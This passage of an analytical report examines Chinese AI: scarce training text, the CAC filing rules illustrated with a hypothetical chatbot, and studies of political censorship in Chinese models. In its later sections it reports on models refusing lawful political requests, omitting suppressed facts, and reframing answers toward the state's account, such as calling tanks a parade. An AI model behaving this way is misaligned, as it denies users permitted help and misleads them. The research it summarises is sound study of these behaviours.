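The losses were larger for *Yuan 1.0* (2021), an early Chinese model. Its developers started with 20.9 terabytes of books, encyclopaedias and public datasets, plus pages from Common Crawl, and kept 5 terabytes, less than a quarter. English text goes through similar filters, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their pollution figures apply to it, so it is unclear whether cleaning widens or narrows the gap between the two languages.

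### Why is good Chinese text scarce?

Much of what Chinese people write goes into apps. WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, don't share their data with outside developers, according to The Next Web. The consultancy Sinolytics points out that the apps' owners, Tencent and ByteDance, can train on material from their own social networks, while small start-ups can't. DeepSeek and Moonshot have released some of China's strongest models without owning a large social network, which suggests that this material isn't essential.

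Older websites have also disappeared, though the usual evidence for this is weak. Hot Air's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025), a reposted article, reports that the Chinese share of websites fell from 4.3 percent in 2013 to 1.3 percent. This doesn't prove that sites were deleted, because other languages may have grown faster or Chinese publishers may have moved to apps.

The best-documented removals of Chinese text are those made by the government. Courts published 23 million rulings online in 2020 but only 3 million in 2023, according to Hot Air, and in 2024 the authorities restricted court documents to people within the judicial system, Sinolytics reports. *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes how Beijing also cancelled official economic statistics and banned unflattering private estimates. These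 decisions deprive developers of useful specialist material, but that material is a small part of all Chinese text.

The wider effect of censorship on the amount of text can't be measured, because nobody can count what people decided not to write, but its effect on the mix of text is easier to see. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* found that 1.64 percent of the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX matched scripted news articles or texts from a Communist Party study app. The share was up to 24 percent among documents that mentioned the party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee. Chinese Wikipedia supplied only about 0.04 percent of the collection.

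*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports a much lower share for another collection, FineWeb-2, where 0.2 percent of Chinese pages come from state media. It counted only pages from state outlets, while the CulturaX study could also find copies of their articles on other sites. Both studies suggest that state media are a small part of Chinese training text overall. But they are a large part of the text on political subjects, which can affect a model's answers even if its developer never censors them.

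State control can also make the web cleaner. Gambling phrases fell from 5.3 percent of the Chinese sample in 2021 to 0.2 percent in 2026, a drop that Zhang and colleagues link to a police campaign against cross-border gambling.

The evidence on scholarship and copyright is mostly anecdotal. Sun Maosong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has urged the authorities to digitise archives, manuscripts and scientific literature, which suggests that a lot remains on paper. Huaxia Publishing House has printed a ban on AI training in one of its books. The Next Web reports both examples, but neither shows how much text developers have lost.

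Hospitals, government offices and companies also keep data to themselves. Sinolytics found that access to public health data was highly restricted, and that companies feared losing business or intellectual property if they shared their data. Beijing has limited foreigners' access to Chinese data, which hurts foreign developers more than Chinese ones.

### What is the government doing about it?

Beijing has treated data as an economic resource, like land or labour, since 2020. The National Data Administration, which runs this policy, issued a plan for industry datasets in June 2026. Its aims include increasing supply, improving labelling and widening use (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, *National Data Administration Launches Six Major Actions*, 2026). *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) describes the plan as a foundation for AI Plus.

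The plan covers manufacturing, energy, health care, finance, farming, self-driving cars and robots. A draft translated by CSET asks leading companies to open their datasets to the rest of their industry. The plan's main target is vague. By the end of 2028, China should have "a number of" industrial datasets that users have tested in practice, according to CSET.

The reported results below are more precise. They come from Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026), an earlier Xinhua report in Korean, and GDN Online (2026). A petabyte is a thousand terabytes.

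| Date in 2026 | High-quality datasets | Total size (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | 116,000 | 960 |
| End of June | 120,000 | 1,565 |
| August | 126,000 | 1,815 |

Very little of this can be ordinary text, because Common Crawl's archive since 2008 is only a little over 10 petabytes. Most of the state's total is probably video, scans and machine readings. The first 104 model datasets included one for inspecting power plants and one of public credit files, according to the Jiangsu provincial government's *Four Projects from Jiangsu Make the List* (2025). The programme therefore addresses the shortage of specialist data much more than the shortage of good Chinese prose.

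It is also hard to tell how many developers can use the data. A national platform began trial operation on 29 April, and a month later it had made 1,350 datasets public, about 1 percent of the official total. Officials count datasets and petabytes, but those counts don't show whether any model has improved. The Jamestown Foundation says the government also wants to use the data for policing and the social credit system, so better models are only one of its aims.

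About 140,000 people label data in seven pilot cities, and the government plans to add 32 more, according to MLex's *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (2026). In November, according to a report carried by Xinhua, the data administration said that labelling was moving from simple tags to records of how a task is done, with experts closely involved. It also said that model companies used to ask whether there was any data, and now want enough high-quality data of the right kind.

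State-backed laboratories have done more for general text. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built the WuDao and CCI3 collections, and Shanghai AI Laboratory built WanJuan. All three are among the five collections with less than 1 percent pollution. *CCI3.0-HQ* (2024) describes a more strictly filtered version of CCI3, with 500 gigabytes selected using a small model trained on 140,000 rated samples.

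Some supporters of a national collection also have political goals. Li Dong (2024), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' library, wants it to be open to the public and to follow the correct political direction. Developers would welcome the openness, but selecting data on political grounds could make it less varied.

### What carries over from one language to another?

If a model could learn everything from English, a shortage of Chinese text would hardly matter. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, tested how far one language helps with another in 774 training experiments. They trained a model on d tokens of one language and measured its prediction error. They then trained a second model on equal parts of that language and another, and counted the tokens, T, that it needed to reach the same error. The score is

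−(T − 2d) / d

If d is 42 billion, a bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens scores zero, because the second language neither helped nor hurt. A model that needs only 63 billion scores +0.5.

English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages tested. But the average score was negative, at −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. These results are discouraging for combining English and Chinese, which use different scripts, but they come from models with two billion parameters, and larger models have more capacity for several languages. The team also estimated that a developer who quadruples the number of languages needs 32 percent less data in each if the model is 1.4 times as large.

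*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) found that adding training data in another language made models worse at English in all four language pairs it tested, while English data was more useful to the other languages than they were to English. A developer that wants a good Chinese model therefore has more reason to add English data than an American developer does to add Chinese data.

In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one language can recall it in another. They invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted them into training text in one or both of two languages. They then asked the model about each fact in both languages.

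For a small English–Arabic model, seeing a fact in the other language helped 0.9 percent as much as seeing it in the language of the question, so for a question in Arabic, about 110 mentions in English did as much good as one in Arabic. The figure was 1.9 percent for English and Russian, and 5.9 percent for a larger, seven-billion-parameter model.

The researchers traced much of the problem to languages using separate tokens. They trained a model on two copies of English, each with its own set of tokens, and it failed to transfer facts from one copy to the other even though the grammar and vocabulary were identical. They didn't test Chinese, but it shares few tokens with English, so the same problem probably occurs between the two languages.

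These models are far smaller than DeepSeek's, and they had only the first stage of training. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that larger models are better at transferring knowledge between languages, although the gains shrink as models grow. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence about a frontier model.

Mathematical skill seems to transfer better between languages. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on problems in different languages. With the total amount of data fixed, replacing half of the English with Russian raised the score from 55.8 to 57.9. Adding Chinese versions of the English problems also improved transfer, by about as much as adding Russian, German or Bengali versions.

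Developers can fill some of the remaining gaps with synthetic (model-written) text. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025) released a set of model-written Chinese textbooks and another of conversations in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus*. Developers can also translate English text into Chinese. Neither method can recover a court ruling that no longer exists online, and a model trained on textbooks it wrote may repeat its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code needs little Chinese text, and distillation provides more training examples.

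### Does the shortage slow Chinese developers?

If a shortage of Chinese text were holding Chinese developers back, they should do worst on tests in Chinese. DeepSeek's results for V3, from December 2024, point the other way:

| Short factual questions | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 24.9% | 38.2% | 28.4% |
| In Chinese | 64.8% | 59.3% | 51.3% |

The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so only the order within each row is meaningful. DeepSeek attributed the pattern to devoting more of V3's training to Chinese knowledge. The test is two years old and DeepSeek ran it itself, but the result makes sense because American developers face the same shortage and have less reason to work around it. For instance, only 8 percent of the tokens Meta used to train Llama 3 were non-English, according to Longpre and colleagues.

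User votes on Arena are weak evidence of how well models perform in Chinese. *Whose Facts Count?* examined 600 conversations from an early release of the site's data and found that only 11 were in Chinese.

The estimate that Chinese models are several months behind US models comes mainly from tests of code, mathematics, science and hacking. Training on more Chinese novels or news articles would do little to raise those scores. The Next Web claims that Chinese developers pay more per useful token because their models have less native-language material to learn from, but it offers no evidence. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, models improved with more data at a similar rate in Chinese and English. Hindi and Swahili models did worse because they were trained on the same text many times, but the team treats Chinese, like English, as a language with ample text.

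Yu and colleagues say that a scarcity of good Chinese data often limits Chinese models. This may be true for smaller teams that depend on public collections, though people who release a dataset have a reason to stress the need for it. The laboratories that Graylin and colleagues visited complained mainly about export controls and the US trade blacklist. That doesn't prove data is a smaller problem, since the laboratories were talking to Americans, who could do something about the blacklist but not about the supply of good Chinese data.

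A lack of specialist data could become more serious, especially for developers who expect to reach AGI through robots and other machines. They need records of movements, forces and mistakes, which hardly exist on the web in any language. Chinese factories could supply many of these records if their owners are willing to share the data.

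## What must a developer do before releasing a model in China?

Before a developer offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it usually has to test the model for prohibited content and complete a filing with the CAC. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Developers can train a model, experiment with it and use it internally without filing, so the rules probably slow public launches more than research.

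The main rule is the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou trains a language model and wants to turn it into a chatbot called Heron.

### Does Heron have to file?

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They exempt companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. The start-up therefore does not need to file if it only trains Heron, lets its own engineers write code with it, or sells it to customers abroad.

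The rules are less clear for open-weight models, because the Interim Measures don't mention them. Posting Heron's parameters for download is arguably not providing content to the public, but a company that downloads them and opens a chatbot in China is clearly providing a service.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Interim Measures don't define that phrase, but a chatbot that discusses any subject with millions of people can influence opinion, so the start-up should assume it covers Heron. The CAC has also created a separate filing for generative AI services, based on the same rules, and this is the filing it counts in its totals.

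Companies that don't train a model have an easier route. If the start-up built Heron on another company's already filed model, called through an API, it would only need to register with the local branch of the CAC. Companies had registered 955 applications this way by the end of October.

### What may the model learn from?

The start-up must consider the rules before it trains any model it plans to release. Article 7 requires that its data and any foundation model it builds on come from lawful sources. The start-up must also respect intellectual property and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information.

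The details are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, a data seller or a public dataset, the start-up must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it can't collect from that source. Before training, it must check the data it collected in the same way, against the same limit.

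Zhang and colleagues' audit of Chinese web text gives a rough idea of what this limit excludes. They measured spam, which is a different test, but by that measure the Chinese part of CulturaX would pass and the Chinese part of mC4 would fail.

After the 5 percent check, the start-up must filter all the data it keeps. People check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must be clean.

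The test for personal information is much stricter on paper. Assessors draw another 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item that contains personal information needs consent or another legal basis. If just one item in 1,000 lacked both, the chance of a clean sample would be

0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 percent

A developer that trains on billions of web pages can't ask permission from everyone mentioned in them, but Chinese privacy law allows reasonable use of information that is already public, which probably covers much of the personal information on those pages. In a note on its translation, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the strictest requirements are, given how fast Chinese companies release new models.

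The standard's predecessor was TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), published by TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. The 2024 document has the same 5 percent limit and number of risks, but it also bans training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. A strict reading of the ban could exclude Wikipedia. The 2025 standard drops this ban from its data requirements. It also no longer requires companies building on someone else's foundation model to use one that has completed filing, although they still need such a model to register with a local CAC branch.

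### How many questions can Heron get wrong?

The standard lists 31 risks that the start-up must test for:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, pornography and harmful false information;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, including copyright infringement and leaks of trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy or reputation;
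- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medicine, namely answers that are grossly inaccurate and answers that are no help.

To test Heron, the start-up needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. There must be at least 50 on each of the first 17 and 20 on each of the others. It also needs at least 500 questions that Heron should refuse and 500 that it shouldn't, and it must update all of these every month. The smallest permitted tests allow the following mistakes:

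| Test | Questions | Required result | Mistakes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, checked by people | 1,000 | At least 90% safe | 100 |
| Safe answers, checked by software | 1,000 | At least 90% safe | 100 |
| Questions Heron should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions Heron should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

Heron has to pass all four. If it gives more than 100 unsafe answers in the human check, it fails, however well it does on the rest.

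Luck has little effect on the human check. A model that gives unsafe answers 12 percent of the time has about a 3 percent chance of passing, while one that does so 8 percent of the time would almost always pass. The refusal tests are less reliable because they are smaller. A model that wrongly answers 7 percent of the questions it should refuse has about a one-in-ten chance of passing that test.

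The overall score also counts every unsafe answer equally. In a bank of 2,000 questions, as few as 50 need to concern subversion of the state. A model that failed all of those would get about 25 of the 1,000 sampled questions wrong and could still pass easily if it did well on the rest. But it would be unwise for a developer to rely on this, because the Interim Measures prohibit such content outright, without the test's 10 percent allowance.

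The requirement in the last row of the table discourages developers from making Heron refuse everything sensitive. The questions it should answer have to cover 13 subjects, including China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. But a subject can make up as little as 4 percent of these questions, so a model could refuse every question about China's political system and still usually pass. Whether a model can pass this test doesn't show how it actually behaves on political subjects.

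### Filing and launch

The start-up applies through its local CAC branch, and the central CAC completes the filing. Under TC260-003, the start-up should submit a report on its own safety assessment. Regulators can ask how it chose and labelled its training data and how its algorithm works, and it must provide technical help and data under Article 19. Once Heron is running, the start-up must display the model's name and filing number.

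After launch, the start-up is legally responsible for Heron's output as a producer of online content. If it finds that Heron has generated something illegal, it must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with Heron, report them and keep records. It has to handle complaints, protect what users type and try to keep children from becoming addicted to Heron.

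The standard also requires the start-up to have enough people monitoring the service, update its list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords every week, and let users opt out, within about four clicks, of having their conversations used for training. After an important update to the model, the start-up must repeat its internal safety assessment.

### Rules added since 2023

Since September 2025, China has generally required AI-generated text, images, sound and video to carry a visible or audible label, plus hidden information in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files for these marks. A user can ask for content without the visible label, but the provider must explain that the user is then responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months.

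The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers AI for the first time. Its new article provides for state support for research, training data and computing infrastructure, and for closer safety supervision, but it imposes few precise duties on developers. The higher penalties elsewhere in the law matter more. A company that fails to stop prohibited information can now be fined up to 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) if the consequences are especially serious, and can lose its licence to operate.

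Measures on human-like AI services, such as virtual companions, took effect in July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The CAC's draft of December 2025 would have required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a human take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Heron would have to follow the final measures if its developers gave it a personality and marketed it as a friend. Only one of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October was of this kind.

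### What is binding and what is recommended?

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | In force August 2023 | Binding |
| TC260-003 | Released February 2024 | Technical guidance |
| Labelling measures and their technical standard, GB 45438-2025 | In force September 2025 | Binding |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | In force November 2025 | Recommended |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Binding |
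| Measures on human-like AI services | In force July 2026 | Binding |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Released September 2026 | Guidance |

Chinese national standards labelled "GB" are mandatory, and those labelled "GB/T" are recommended. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued GB/T 45654 as a recommended standard, so the start-up doesn't break the law just by asking 1,900 questions instead of 2,000. But according to its text, the standard supports filing, registration and testing, and regulators can use it as a reference. Few start-ups would want to ignore it, because they would then need another way to convince regulators that their models were safe.

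TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much further from binding law. Its stated aim is to build consensus on managing risks, including those from AI agents and self-improving AI. TC260-003 also warned providers about models that could deceive people or copy or modify themselves. Chinese regulators therefore do consider dangers associated with AGI, but they address them mainly in guidance, and the detailed filing tests cover content.

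China still has no general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for AI's "sound development" (Geopolitechs, *China’s AI Law*, 2025). Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, argued that this reflected a broader legislative strategy rather than a loss of urgency.

The government has since become keener on a comprehensive AI law. In May 2026 the State Council planned to speed up work on one (MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026)), and the business news site Caixin reported that an NDRC official repeated the promise on 3 November. But the legislature had planned only to step up its research in 2026 (MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026)), so the government's statements don't mean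 a law is close.

### How much delay and work do the rules cause?

Nobody outside the CAC can say how long filing normally takes. The CAC lists the services that complete the process, but doesn't publish how many applied, how many failed or how long applicants waited.

The number of completed filings has been rising. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 446 in 2025 and 748 in total by the end of the year. That leaves 497 for the first ten months of 2026, or about 50 a month, up from about 37 a month in 2025. The CAC can evidently handle a growing number of services, though applications may have grown even faster.

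Individual cases are hard to interpret. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until 31 August, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. That period was unusual because the rules were still new. Apple launched its Apple Intelligence features in the United States in October 2024, and their Chinese filing was extended to iPads and laptops only in November 2026, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). But Apple is a foreign company affected by a trade dispute, so its wait shows little about how long a Chinese start-up should expect to wait.

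A rough calculation suggests that the tests themselves don't need a large staff. For a text-only chatbot, people must check at least 4,000 items of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 responses to the refusal questions. At two minutes each, that is

5,600 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 187 hours

or less than five weeks' work for one person. This leaves out writing the questions, reviewing safety training data, keeping records and fixing whatever the tests reveal, which together could easily take longer. It also leaves out the continuing work of monitoring the service. DeepSeek's V3 report counts its business and compliance staff together, so it doesn't show how many people work on compliance.

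Enforcement has become more serious. In June 2025 Shanghai's CAC branch announced penalties that Geopolitechs describes as the first publicly disclosed under the Interim Measures. Regulators had ordered several services offline, some because they had skipped the security assessment, and were investigating three companies for putting theirs back online without approval. The three companies' sites had copied voices without consent or generated pornography, violent images and guides to exposing people's private information.

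Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a national CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products by July 2026. "Dealt with" can mean anything from a warning to removal. The total is over six times the number of services and applications that have ever filed or registered, so most of the products must never have done either.

The CAC has also penalised large companies. It sanctioned Jianying and Jimeng AI, two ByteDance apps, for labelling violations, according to Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to the labelling rules and to new rules for particular sectors.

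### Do start-ups suffer more?

The requirements are probably harder on start-ups that train their own models than on large companies, because much of the work is the same for a company with 50 employees as for Alibaba. Both need at least 2,000 test questions and weekly keyword updates, but Alibaba already has lawyers, content moderators and years of experience with the CAC. A start-up with one product also can't earn money from other services while it waits for approval.

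Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped to draft GB/T 45654, the standard that new competitors have to meet.

But most start-ups don't train large models. They can build on a filed model and register locally, which spares them much of the cost and gives them a reason to become customers of Alibaba or DeepSeek. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in that period, up 28 percent from a year earlier. The rules haven't stopped people from founding companies, although this figure doesn't show how many gave up on training their own models.

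The government acknowledges that compliance is a burden. At the same November press conference, the NDRC official promised transition periods, guidance and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try new products under supervision, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026).

### Do the rules slow progress?

The case that these rules slow developers down starts with timing. Chinese law calls the procedure a filing, but the Shanghai cases show that it works much more like a licence. A developer can't be sure when it can launch, and each month of delay means fewer users, less revenue and less feedback. The data rules also affect training. If Heron fails because of something it learned, filtering its answers may not be enough, and the start-up may have to retrain it.

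The stronger case is that the rules mostly spare research, at least for the leading developers. The exemption covers the work that matters most for reaching the frontier, including training runs, failed experiments and models that help a company's own engineers. Developers also release models often, which suggests that filing doesn't delay each release for long. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after Kimi K3, and Zhipu released two models in November. In September and October the CAC recorded a change to only one existing filing, which suggests that ordinary upgrades rarely require developers to amend their filings, though they may file some upgrades as new services.

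Company leaders have blamed chips for trailing US developers. They would be unwise to criticise the CAC in public, so their silence about filing is only weak evidence that it causes no trouble. Even so, a delay of a few weeks or months before a Chinese launch wouldn't explain why a model scored lower than US models on the day its developer released it.

### What do the EU and the United States require?

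China checks almost any public chatbot for the content it might produce, whatever the size of the underlying model. The strictest European and Californian rules apply only to the largest models and concern catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Neither Europe nor California normally requires a developer to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model.

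In the EU, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and report on the risks of each new model when they release it. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which China's Interim Measures do not cover. Illinois passed an AI safety law in July. There is no equivalent federal law, and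 the US government's new framework for evaluating advanced models is voluntary, according to the Chinese industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). The federal government can still intervene, as it did when it initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would put it just below the EU threshold and far below California's. The estimate leaves out some of the training, so the true figure could exceed the EU threshold.

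On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published its own policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The policy sorts unreleased models into three risk tiers and describes how the company approves releases, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The EU's code of practice for the largest models covers almost exactly the same four risks, so DeepSeek may have written its policy partly with European regulators in mind.

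## What do information controls do to Chinese models?

Chinese models often refuse questions about Chinese politics, leave out facts the government suppresses, or repeat its account of events. Developers train much of this behaviour into the models, so it remains when someone downloads the weights. The controls appear to do little harm to the models' other abilities so far, although nobody has compared two versions of a frontier model, one trained with the controls and one without.

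### Where control enters a model

Developers can first control what goes into a model's training data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with Meta's Llama 2, whose original training data contained almost no Chinese state media. The researchers trained it further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news. The new version gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80 percent of the time, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic, while the original called it an autocracy. The same articles would probably have less effect if a developer mixed them into trillions of tokens of other text.

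The developer can then train the model on approved answers. *Adversarial Alignment* (2026) describes how to produce these answers with three models. The first writes hostile or leading questions about China, the second answers them under an instruction to "always adhere to the Chinese position", and the third checks the text against Chinese law and "core socialist values".

The last two controls are part of the service that runs the model. The operator can put hidden instructions before every user's question, and separate filters can block a question or an answer.

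Downloaded weights don't include the instructions and filters that a developer adds to its hosted model, so any censorship that remains must come from training. Comparing the two versions doesn't show whether that censorship comes from the choice of training data or from later training on approved answers, because both change the weights.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, ran DeepSeek's R1 this way and found that it still censored its answers. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three US models treated as harmless. R1 gave a stock pro-government answer to 97 percent of them and refused the rest, in both cases skipping the reasoning it normally writes before answering. The researchers kept only prompts that R1 censored, so these figures show how it censors but not how often. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified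 internal features linked to Chinese government positions in both R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which is further evidence that the control is in the weights.

Comparing how the same model behaves through different services can reveal filters. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) found that Moonshot's own API rejected 20 questions for Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". When Spörer sent identical requests through another company's service, which passed them to the same Moonshot systems, Kimi answered all 20.

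Kimi K3 seems to have both kinds of control. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) measured how often 19 models helped with political claims. Kimi K3's rate was 64 percentage points lower for claims critical of China than for other political claims. Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts, which can explain at most 27.5 of those points. The rest of the gap must come from the model or from hidden instructions.

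### How often do the models refuse or leave things out?

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five US models. They asked each question 100 times, in Chinese and, for all but one model, in English. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 percent. No US model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

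The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability or general caution can't explain most of it. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese text contributed to refusals, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and US models. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least often, was also the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. That is consistent with regulation causing refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of a university, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved the cause.

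Counting only refusals underestimates how much Chinese models censor. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek's R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. DeepSeek's API blocked or returned nothing for 12 of them. On another 72, R1 wrote relevant reasoning and then gave an answer that contained none of the topic's key terms. An audit that looked only for blocks would have missed six out of seven of these 84 cases. None of the 20 comparison topics unrelated to China produced either result.

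The word count is a crude measure, since an answer can discuss a topic in other words, or name it and still leave out what matters. The result is compatible with the skipped reasoning reported in *R1dacted*, because that paper counted an answer as censored only if the reasoning was missing and so would not have picked up these cases.

### Criticism, organising and China itself

The most informative experiment on refusals is in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. To compare places, they changed only the place names, so the same petition was set in Beijing, Washington or an invented city. They also varied whether the user supported or opposed the government, and whether the user wanted to organise people or just express an opinion. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8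 Max and Kimi K2.6) and four US models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

| Request (in English) | Refused by Chinese models | Refused by US models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign country | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organises people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Only expresses an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for the same petition in a Chinese city.

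Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government and 42 percent of requests that only criticised it. This resembles earlier findings that censors of Chinese social media worried more about collective action than about complaints. But the models still refused a lot of ordinary criticism. When asked to classify such criticism, three of the four models correctly identified it as not organising anyone 95 percent of the time, so they could distinguish the two.

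When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between Chinese and foreign settings was about 20 points, compared with 62 in English. The models also dodged 23 percent of the requests in Chinese without openly refusing, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting those answers as refusals would remove only part of the difference between the gaps in the two languages.

### From refusing to reframing

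Newer models may refuse less because they have learned to give the government's account instead. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Chinese and two Western models that describe images. The 21,708 trials, in Chinese and English, used 200 images, altered copies of some of them, and text questions about the same subjects. A response counted as "state-aligned" if it advanced the government's account, for instance by calling a detention facility a vocational training centre.

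| Alibaba model | Refused | State-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

A user who gets a false answer, such as that a column of tanks is a military parade, may not know to look elsewhere, as they would after a refusal.

This is one family of small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the versions also differ in size and design. Typical answers became about four times as long, which left more room for a slanted phrase. Another AI model scored the responses. Three human experts checked a sample and found that it had missed more than half of the slanted responses, so the true rates are probably higher. All the models were open-weight, so filters can't explain the trend.

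Chinese models gave state-aligned responses 12.9 percent of the time and Western models 4.0 percent, but with only two Western models, the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The evidence for an effect of language was stronger, as every model, including the Western ones, slanted more in Chinese.

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) reports the opposite pattern for Taiwan. Ko asked 17 models ten questions about the island's status in Chinese and English. GPT-5.2 passed all ten in each language, and Qwen3 Max passed none in either. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English. Ko takes this as a sign that developers deliberately aim Beijing's message at foreigners, but a difference of four questions is far too small to support that conclusion. Even if every difference went in the same direction, a gap that size would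 occur by chance about one time in eight.

Ko is also a member of Taiwan's parliament and did most of the scoring. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty of the Republic of China (Taiwan), so a neutral answer could fail. The test therefore measures agreement with a political position as well as knowledge of facts, but it still shows a large difference between Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2.

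### Do US models refuse the same questions?

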